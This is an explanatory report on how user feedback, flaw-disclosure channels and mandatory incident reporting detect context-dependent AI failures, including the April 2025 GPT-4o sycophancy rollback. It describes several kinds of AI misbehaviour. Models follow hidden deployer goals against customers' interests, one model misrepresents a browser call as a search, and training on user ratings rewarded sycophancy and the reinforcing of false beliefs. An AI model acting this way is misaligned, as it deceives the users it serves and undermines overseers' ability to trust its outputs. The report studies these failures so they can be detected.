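# How well user reports and mandatory incident reports detect AI failures that depend on context

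## Failures that depend on context, and what it takes to detect them after release

A context-dependent failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that occurs only, or far more often, under particular conditions, such as a very long conversation, an unusual set of connected tools or the private instructions of the business that runs the system. Companies test their systems before release, but users create conditions that no tester tried, and some failures appear only under those conditions. Whether the people who can fix these failures learn of them depends largely on users who complain and on laws that require companies to report.

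Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer a person's message with text. The company that trains a model is its developer. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its work or services, such as an airline with a chat assistant on its website. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses the word "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market. The end user is the person who interacts with the system, who may not be the person it harms. For example, a recruiter can use a faulty screening tool without noticing a problem, while an applicant loses the job because of it.

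Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also counts "near harm" events as incidents. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* keeps "incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential harm. Laws define narrower categories, such as "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California. A context-dependent failure need not be an incident, because a model may give the same wrong answer many times before somebody acts on it.

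### Two examples of context

Conversation length is the simplest case. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) spread the options in medical multiple-choice questions over several turns, whereas testers normally present them all at once. The model first chose between two answers. Each later turn added another wrong answer, and the model had to keep its choice or switch. A second version removed the correct answer, so the model should have kept "none of the above" throughout. On clinical cases from American medical journals, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy when the options came one by one, but its rate of correctly keeping "none of the above" fell by 29.5 points. A tester who checked only whether the model could defend a right answer would have found very little wrong with it.

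A failure may also depend on a combination of conditions. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) reports that the model Qwen2.5 became less accurate and said "I don't know" less often as conversations containing misleading material grew longer. This pattern was absent at baseline and appeared only when conversations were both long and misleading. Such failures are hard to test for because the number of combinations grows much faster than the list of conditions.

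Another kind of context is the system prompt, the deployer's instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an airline customer who asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without special instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason. Of the 15 models in the study, 14 followed hidden goals of this kind; the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed them in at most 2.1% of replies. People may disagree about whether the model or the airline is at fault, but a customer who takes the voucher is $270 worse off either way. A developer who tests the model without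 that system prompt would miss the failure.

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and found that roughly 40% contained at least one instruction that works against users' interests.

Both examples involve a latent context, meaning a condition that affects a model's behaviour but that testers did not vary or could not see. The channel used to send a message can also be a latent context. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the same account of an injury after a fight, 30 times per model and channel. Through the text apps and the companies' programming interfaces, every reply told the person to seek medical care. Through the voice apps, 10 to 25 of the 30 replies did, depending on the model. The programming interfaces ran different versions of the models from the apps, so the channel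 may not explain the whole gap. The study also used only one story. Still, a tester who used only the programming interfaces would have found no replies that failed to recommend medical care.

### Why tests miss such failures

Most testing of this kind is black-box evaluation: the tester sends inputs, reads outputs and does not look inside the model. How likely such tests are to catch a context-dependent failure follows from two numbers. Let q be the share of all use in which the context occurs, and p the failure rate within that context. The overall failure rate is then

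f = q × p.

Suppose that a context turns up in one conversation in 10,000 and that the model fails in one in 100 of those. Then f is one in a million. If testers run n tests that are representative of real use, the chance that they find nothing is

(1 − f)^n.

If a failure occurs in one in a million conversations, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100,000 tests. A clean result is therefore likely whether or not the system has this failure. Yet a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily.

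Testers need about 3/f tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate f. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 tests requires 2,996 tests. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations requires about three million. Suppose this failure occurs only in a context that makes up a fraction q = 1/10,000 of conversations, and that its rate within that context is p = 1/100. If testers know the context, they can run every test inside it, and about 3/p = 300 tests are enough. This is arguably the best reason to care about user reports, because a complaint that identifies the context can reduce the number of tests needed by a factor of 1/q, which is 10,000 in this example.

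All this optimistically assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the test set never contains the context that causes a failure, no number of tests will reveal it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, but whose owner encounters snow on nearly every trip.

Srivastava also proves a general limit. Let e be the share of tests in which the context occurs, q its share of real use as before, and L the difference in average loss (on a scale from 0 to 1) between use inside the context and use outside it. However an evaluator turns n random tests into an estimate of the risk in real use, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

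(q × L / 4) × (1 − e)^n.

When e is zero, the second factor stays at 1 and the error never shrinks. The proof relies on a worst case, a model that behaves exactly like a safe one everywhere outside the context, and Srivastava says that ordinary models need not be like that. Real failures often leave hints, and an experienced tester might well think to test long conversations. The theorem therefore shows that black-box tests alone can't provide a guarantee, but it doesn't show that testers will usually fail.

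Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give two reasons why tests miss failures. Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while models in use process billions a day, and test queries differ from real ones. Their method addresses only the difference in scale. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even when that likelihood is tiny, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so its forecasts leave out any context missing from the tests.

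OpenAI has gone further towards realistic tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003% of conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur nearly 3,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

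The researchers' worst forecast was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for one release and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and live environments, meaning that the test itself introduced a hidden context.

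The simulation's exclusions matter even more here. The main experiments exclude conversations with file attachments, traffic from the business version of ChatGPT, and all traffic through OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. An airline's hidden instruction to push vouchers would fall into that last category. In these excluded contexts, e is zero even for an unusually representative pre-release test, so failures can be detected only after release.

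### The steps between a failure and a response

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue for reporting systems on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. A report, however, comes fairly late in the story. Before a developer or a public authority can act on what users experienced, the failure has to pass through these steps:

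1. The failure occurs.
2. Someone notices that something went wrong.
3. That person attributes it to the AI system, and not to bad luck or a mistake of their own.
4. They report it to somebody.
5. The recipient passes the report on to an organisation that can act.
6. Someone there recognises that separate reports describe one pattern.
7. The event meets or misses the threshold at which a law requires a report to the authorities.

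Cases drop out at each step, and the losses compound. For illustration, if half of the remaining cases passed each of steps 2 to 5, about six of the 100 daily failures in the calculation above would be left. The real shares will differ between steps and between failures. The airline's customer, for instance, would probably drop out at step 2, because the assistant's advice was friendly and confident and gave no sign that the assistant had a goal of its own.

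Automated monitoring can skip the early steps, because a developer's software can flag a conversation that no user complained about. But Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. They add that companies may not see harms that are spread thinly over many people, so detection depends entirely on the people affected.

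User reports are voluntary and can cover any problem, serious or trivial, through a feedback button, a support desk or a public database. A legal duty to report binds particular companies, covers only the kinds of event that the law names, and sets a deadline. The two channels therefore miss failures for different reasons. Users don't report problems that they did not notice or did not think worth the trouble, while a company may lawfully leave out anything below the legal threshold and cannot report what it never learned. Legal reporting can also depend on user reports, since a complaint may be how the company finds out that it has something to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats enforcement as one of seven choices in designing such a system. Others include who submits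 and receives the reports, whether harm must already have happened, and whether reporters stay anonymous.

### Four measures of a reporting channel

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a channel picks up. If six of the 100 daily failures reach the developer, sensitivity is 6%.

Precision is the share of reports or alerts that point to a real failure. Suppose the six arrive among 600 complaints, and the other 594 come from misunderstandings, jokes or annoyance at correct answers. Precision is then 1%, so somebody has to read 100 complaints, on average, to find one that matters. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other, because a channel that makes complaining effortless will catch more failures but also more noise.

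Detection delay is the time from the first occurrence of a failure to its recognition by someone able to act. It depends heavily on the number of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the six reports arrive on the first day. A service with 100,000 conversations a day and the same failure rate would have one failure every ten days. At the same sensitivity, it would receive one report about every 160 days, and recognising a pattern takes at least two reports.

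Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, and it turns a count of reports into a rate. The estimate is

failure rate = genuine reports / (exposure × sensitivity).

The estimated failure rate depends on which conversations are counted. If reports capture 6% of failures, six reports imply 100 failures. Across 100 million conversations, that is a rate of one in a million, which a busy developer may reasonably rank low. But the context occurs in only 10,000 of those conversations. If all 10,000 belong to one airline, its assistant fails one customer in 100. To work that out, a developer would have to know that the six complaints share a context, how many conversations take place in it, and how many failures nobody reported.

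## How users notice and report failures

A user report begins when somebody notices that an answer was wrong or harmful. Some failures are easy to notice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that faulty processors can make a model return gibberish, which anyone who sees it would recognize as a failure.

Other errors are visible only to someone who knows the subject. A patient can't tell a wrong dose from a right one if both are stated with the same confidence. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (*Feedback by Design*, 2026) interviewed 16 regular users of chat assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, including verifiability. Expertise doesn't fully remove this barrier. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) studied professional programmers at Google and warn that users may be happy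 with a plausible but subtly wrong answer, or annoyed by a correct one they don't understand.

Some errors please the user, as when a model flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, the researchers found signs that the user had come to hold a distorted belief, for example that intelligence agencies were watching them. Most of these users kept the belief and expressed no regret. At a rate of 0.048%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such cases daily, and few of these users would see anything to report.

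The same researchers looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations in which a user adopted a false belief had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was much lower in conversations where users had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it. These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply.

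*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on hypothetical personal conflicts. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 0.6 points above a baseline of 4.9 and were more inclined to use the assistant again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

The person harmed may not be in the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, distorted claims were most often about a third person's mind, as when the assistant called a man "clearly a narcissist". He can't give the response a thumbs down and, like the rejected job applicant, may never learn that an AI system was involved.

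### Where a complaint can go

The easiest way to report a failure is with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. Any user can press them, and each press records only whether the user rated the reply good or bad. Software usually processes these ratings before a person sees them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for them. The company compares total ratings when it tries a new model on a small group of users, and it has used ratings in training. Neither use requires anyone to read the conversation behind a particular thumbs-down.

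A report form takes more effort to complete and captures more information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including OpenAI's form for users to report content that breaks its policies or falls short of expectations. The form has six to nine required fields. It was the only one of the 12 systems that offered no anonymity, no process for sharing reports with other organisations and no route to public disclosure. OpenAI's other form in the survey is not meant for ordinary users, so what they report stays inside the company unless they publish it themselves.

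Customer support lets users discuss a problem with the company. Chen and colleagues describe how customers of Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, open tickets about error messages or delays. Microsoft assigns each ticket to a team of engineers, who may undo a recent change or fix the code. Sometimes they advise the customer to reword the prompt or switch to a more stable model, which solves the customer's problem without changing the original model. People who use another company's chatbot have to start with that company's support desk, which may not pass the complaint on.

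Anyone can post any kind of complaint on public forums and social media. Longpre and colleagues note that many people post jailbreaks there (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), which they attribute partly to official channels being hard to find. Nobody is required to read these posts, so complaints get attention by spreading, which favours failures that are funny, shocking or obvious from a screenshot.

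Security and flaw-disclosure programmes are for people who deliberately look for faults. Anthropic and OpenAI run theirs through the outside platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, while Google runs its own. Specialists sort the reports, and some programmes pay for valid ones. Most programmes are for security holes. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts only three of them in its programme, and directs complaints about content elsewhere. Anthropic has also run a bounty for model safety, but only invited researchers could join. A user who found that a chatbot gives worse medical advice after 40 messages would have some trouble finding a programme that accepts such reports.

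The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar public collection, accept submissions from anyone about any company's system. Their forms are short, with seven and nine required fields respectively, and the AI Incident Database allows anonymous submissions. Both publish incidents for researchers, journalists and officials, but Longpre and colleagues found that neither had a process for passing reports to the systems' developers.

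The databases' definitions and sources also favour certain failures. The AI Incident Database draws heavily on news coverage, though it also has a leaderboard of contributors to encourage submissions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public. That definition excludes cases such as an airline assistant steering customers towards the worse deal for months without the public finding out.

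### How often users give feedback

Measured rates of feedback vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Nam and colleagues followed 372 programmers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts the heart reactions people gave to Meta's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, a dataset of comments users typed to ChatGPT in about a million conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses 109 hand-labelled conversations, including 34 sampled at random from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models.

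| Source | What counts as feedback | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A heart reaction | About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages |
| Nam and colleagues | A thumb up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | A typed comment on the answer | Just under 4% of conversations |
| Nam and colleagues | A positive or negative tone in the next prompt | About 8% of turns |
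| Liu and colleagues | Any typed reaction, including a rephrased request | 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat |

Users report very few failures through the rating buttons. If users rated the 100 daily failures in the earlier example at the rate Nam and colleagues measured for turns, fewer than one failure a day would receive any rating.

The figure in the last row is far higher than the others, but Liu and colleagues count every message in which a user rewords a request, points out a mistake or asks for a missing detail, and their sample is tiny. Still, it suggests that users complain to the chatbot far more often than to the company. Those complaints are hard to recover. GPT-4o-mini found only about 36% of the feedback messages in the researchers' hand-labelled conversations. Many comments are also too vague to help an engineer, and Sharma and colleagues give "wrong" as an example.

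People also give feedback more readily in some contexts than in others. On Meta's chatbot, heart reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. A fall in hearts might therefore alert Meta to a problem with the chatbot's personal writing, but would be a poor way to discover a problem with its tax advice.

Praise can reward bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that, in both datasets they studied, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users congratulated the model for going along with improper requests. Han and colleagues found the same bias in a model they had trained to predict heart reactions, which sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. They then trained chatbots to earn hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test,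 the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them. Its tone became bubblier and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much of this training also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the precision of negative ratings may be quite good. But their sensitivity is low. When users rate fewer than one turn in 100, a developer can conclude almost nothing from the absence of a thumbs-down.

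Better design might get users to give more feedback. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people do tasks with ChatGPT and with a version containing six aids for giving feedback. The participants gave more and better feedback with the aids, but they were volunteers in a study about feedback. Nam and colleagues think people at work have no motive to interrupt what they are doing, and a better feedback form wouldn't give them one.

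### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings both to train GPT-4o and to check it, which resulted in an unusually well-documented failure. The model ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not separate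 the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly came out well. Its standard tests had good results, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

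OpenAI says that some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Khaleej Times, however, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that the team warned against the release. In either version, OpenAI followed favourable user data over human judgement, which it later described as the wrong call.

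The A/B test data deserved less trust than they got, because user ratings had helped to shape the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and the model then scores higher on a test that counts thumbs-ups. The A/B test also looked at usage patterns and side-by-side preferences, but users who enjoy being flattered will also use the model more and prefer it in comparisons.

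OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had shown the company that something was wrong. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder describes a massive public backlash against the absurd flattery, and OpenAI thanks everyone who had spoken up in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of complaints or the channels they came through.

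OpenAI recognised within three days a fault that its own tests had missed, which one could count as a success for user reports. But the conditions were very favourable, because the change was sudden, it affected the default personality of a widely used product, and users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before.

A related failure had none of those advantages and took longer to come to light. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were delighted with the product. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from March, and The Decoder adds that it also had sycophancy problems.

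OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. The promise to let concerns block a launch matters most here, because it allows a few uneasy testers to overrule many contented users.

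### What people catch that monitors miss

Chen and colleagues provide the best available comparison between human reports and automated detection. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. Each incident is a ticket in the company's internal system about a service problem, so it need not involve harm to anyone. People reported 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Human reports were also more reliable than automated monitors in the generative AI services, where 6.6% of human reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of monitor alerts. In the other services, monitors had the lower false alarm rate.

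The 38.3% includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so it is not a measure of user reports. It may also reflect how immature the technology was at the time, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

Most of the faults were very different from the failures of GPT-4o or the airline assistant. The researchers analysed a smaller set of severe incidents by hand, and found that 49.8% were slow or unavailable services and 35.7% were failed deployments. In the other 14.5%, the service ran normally but the output was bad, either because answers were low-quality (10.7%) or because content filters let through harmful material or blocked harmless requests (3.8%).

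A monitor can catch an outage with a simple rule, such as an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. That rule would miss a sycophantic reply, because the call itself succeeds. Chen and colleagues note that users often identify and report bad outputs. People therefore probably account for more than 38.3% of detections of behavioural failures, though these failures probably go undetected more often than outages do.

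Human reports also took more work to resolve. Engineers reassigned 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of the monitors' alerts, and fixing the problem took longer. On average, Microsoft needed 1.12 units of time to mitigate an AI incident and 0.65 for other incidents (the company doesn't disclose the real durations). These mitigation times don't show how long a fault went unnoticed before it was detected.

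### Structured flaw reports

Over about 30 years, software companies have developed a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a security hole tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair and only then publishes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed an equivalent for AI, with a common register of flaws. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and the creators or deployers state that intent. This definition could exclude some failures that users would most like to report. For example, an airline that tells its assistant to push vouchers could argue that the assistant works as intended.

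Longpre and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers violations of implicit as well as explicit policies on safety, security and other undesirable effects. They base their case for a shared system on the survey of 12 channels and on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Some flaws affect several companies' models, but they found little evidence in the survey that developers share reports with competitors. Someone who wants to alert every affected company therefore has to fill in a separate form for each, and the forms have between seven and 53 fields.

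FLARE-AI is an open-source form that sends one report to many recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could exploit the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. The form has up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. The reporter can download the result as a file that other organisations' software can read, or send it directly to developers, security agencies and incident databases.

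A trial at the DEF CON hacker conference suggests that outsiders can produce usable reports. Participants received documents that described a model's intent and scope, had to back their reports with valid statistics, and could take disputes to an independent panel. But the participants had come to find flaws. FLARE-AI's test sessions likewise asked security researchers to report flaws they had already found, so the sessions don't show whether an ordinary user would notice a failure or fill in the form.

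Shared reporting faces several objections, most of which Longpre and colleagues raise themselves. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids storing reports, but every recipient still holds a copy. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports could flood the system. Smaller developers may lack the staff to connect to it. No design fully satisfies both recipients, who want detail, and reporters, who want a short form.

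More seriously, people who report context-dependent failures often can't know what the context was. Academics in the consultation doubted that outsiders could tell whether a system prompt, the training data or something else had caused a problem in a closed product. A shared form can include space for that information, but the airline's customer can't fill it in without access to the airline's instructions.

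Companies have only partly adopted the idea so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, security bodies and incident databases helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of them have committed to receiving its reports. Participation is voluntary, and the form doesn't prepare submissions for regulators. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up responses.

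## Why most failures are never reported

A failure leads to a user report only if somebody notices it, blames the AI system for it and goes to the trouble of reporting it. The expected number of reports is therefore

reports = failures × P(noticed) × P(attributed) × P(reported).

Each probability covers only the cases that got through the previous step, so P(reported) is the chance that people report a failure they have already noticed and attributed to the AI. Take the 100 daily failures from the earlier example. If users notice 30% of them, attribute half of those to the AI and report 2% of what is left, the developer can expect

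100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.3 reports a day,

or roughly two a week. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a channel can have a sensitivity of only 0.3% even when users notice nearly a third of all failures. If reports arrive independently of one another, there is about a 12% chance of a week with none at all, during which 700 failures occur.

In this example, the last step has the most room for improvement. Perfect attribution would double the number of reports and perfect noticing would slightly more than triple it, while perfect reporting could in principle increase it fiftyfold. The balance is different for the airline's voucher advice, where P(noticed) is close to zero, so a better report form would change almost nothing.

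Public databases miss even more cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a series of stages in which a record of the harm must also survive, reach someone willing to disclose it, be noticed by the people who run the database and fit their definition of an incident. They point out that the biases at these stages multiply, as do the probabilities of passing each one.

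### Why users and companies stay silent

Users often fail to notice errors that sound confident or flattering. Even professionals have difficulty identifying what caused an error. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that errors in medical AI can be hard to detect and that their source is even harder to identify. In one case they describe, a patient got a false negative from an AI-based heart analysis, and the manufacturer later traced the error to a human analyst. People presumably also blame human error when the AI is at fault, as when a chatbot user gets a bad answer and blames the wording of the question.

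Many people who suspect a product is at fault don't know where to report it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* describes a review of 21 studies in which patients were unaware of the reporting systems for medicines or confused by them. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020), a review of 13 studies, found that about a third of health workers also did not know how to report a reaction. Attitudes matter as well as knowledge, according to *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023).

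Patients who do report often say they want to spare others the same experience. If a feedback button gives no reply, they can't tell whether their report helped anyone, so they have little reason to use it again.

Shame probably deters people from reporting failures of AI assistants more than failures of most other products. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes users who sent their partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, then immediately regretted it. To report this, they would have to show a stranger the whole private exchange. The researchers also note that people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

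Companies also have reasons not to report failures. A written record that an AI system hurt a customer may help that customer in court, so a cautious manager has a motive not to create one. A company that reports diligently can look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't. Sometimes nobody thinks there is anything to report. Babic and colleagues imagine hospital software meant to help doctors decide which patients to see first. The doctors find it useless and ignore it, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator hears about the problem. And when one company runs another's model, a complaint made to one may never reach the other.

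Under-reporting is a bigger problem when some groups report less often than others. Suppose an assistant fails English speakers 1,000 times and Spanish speakers 2,000 times, and that 2% of the failures in English are reported but only 0.5% of those in Spanish. The developer then receives 20 reports in English and 10 in Spanish, and may well fix the English version first, even though it works better. Mengesha and colleagues expect public databases to have this kind of bias, towards sudden and dramatic harm to vocal English speakers. For example, they say that a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country would probably go unrecorded.

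Comparisons between products have the same problem. Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports to 823 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They may be worse than the other devices, or more widely used, or their manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting, and we can't tell which from the data. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both times it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

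### How much older reporting systems miss

Medicine has some of the best measurements of under-reporting, because researchers can sometimes count the harm directly and compare it with the reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for side effects among patients. The median share of side effects that never reached the official reporting system was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

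Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings. In five general-practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. But the median rate for serious reactions was 95% in five hospital studies, and 85% across 19 studies of particular drugs and the serious reactions they cause.

Reporting rates vary so widely that the median is a poor guide to any single case. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% were reported to the national programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. The studies in Hazell and Shakir's review also used very different methods. Even intensive monitoring misses some reactions, so the true share that goes unreported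 may be larger.

This variation makes it hard to correct for under-reporting. If 82% of reactions go unreported, 100 reports stand for about 560 reactions, but if 98% do, they stand for 5,000.

Nobody has a comparable figure for medical AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that manufacturers must report certain problems to the FDA, but reporting is optional for clinicians and patients. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from a 14-year period, little more than one per device. They think the number of missing reports is difficult to estimate.

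Recalls offer a partial check on how many failures go unreported. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. They searched the FDA's report database and the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries, and found 22 of the 43 devices in neither source. Users didn't necessarily fail to report the faults in all 22, since a manufacturer may find a fault itself, and the researchers matched records by product name, which can miss some. Still, someone who relied on those two sources would have had no warning about about half of the devices that later needed correcting.

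Near misses seem especially likely to go unreported. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, in which 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. One would normally expect near misses to be more common than harm, so people probably don't report most of them.

Some faults can't appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. People can detect the fault only by comparing all 100 predictions with the outcomes.

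The reasons people don't report drug side effects apply quite well to AI assistants, since chatbot users also struggle to identify causes and find the right form, but the percentages don't carry over. Much of the evidence on drugs concerns health professionals, who have some idea what a side effect looks like, whereas most chatbot users have no such training. A drug is also the same in every packet, while a model's behaviour changes with the system prompt and the conversation, so two reports about one model may describe unrelated failures. In other ways, AI failures are easier to report and investigate, because a rating takes a second and the developer may have stored the full conversation. Pharmaceutical companies have no equivalent record of what happened in a patient's body. Multiplying AI reports by 17 because of Hazell and Shakir's 94% under-reporting figure would therefore be a mistake.

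### Estimating failures that nobody reported

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many cases are missing from both. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches and tags some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch has tags.

For AI failures, the two catches could be user complaints and an automated monitor. Suppose users report 20 failures, the monitor flags 30, and six are on both lists. The monitor has caught six of the 20 failures that users reported, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all failures, the 30 it flagged imply a total of 100. In general,

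estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both lists,

which here is 20 × 30 / 6 = 100. The lists contain 44 different failures between them, so both channels have missed about 56.

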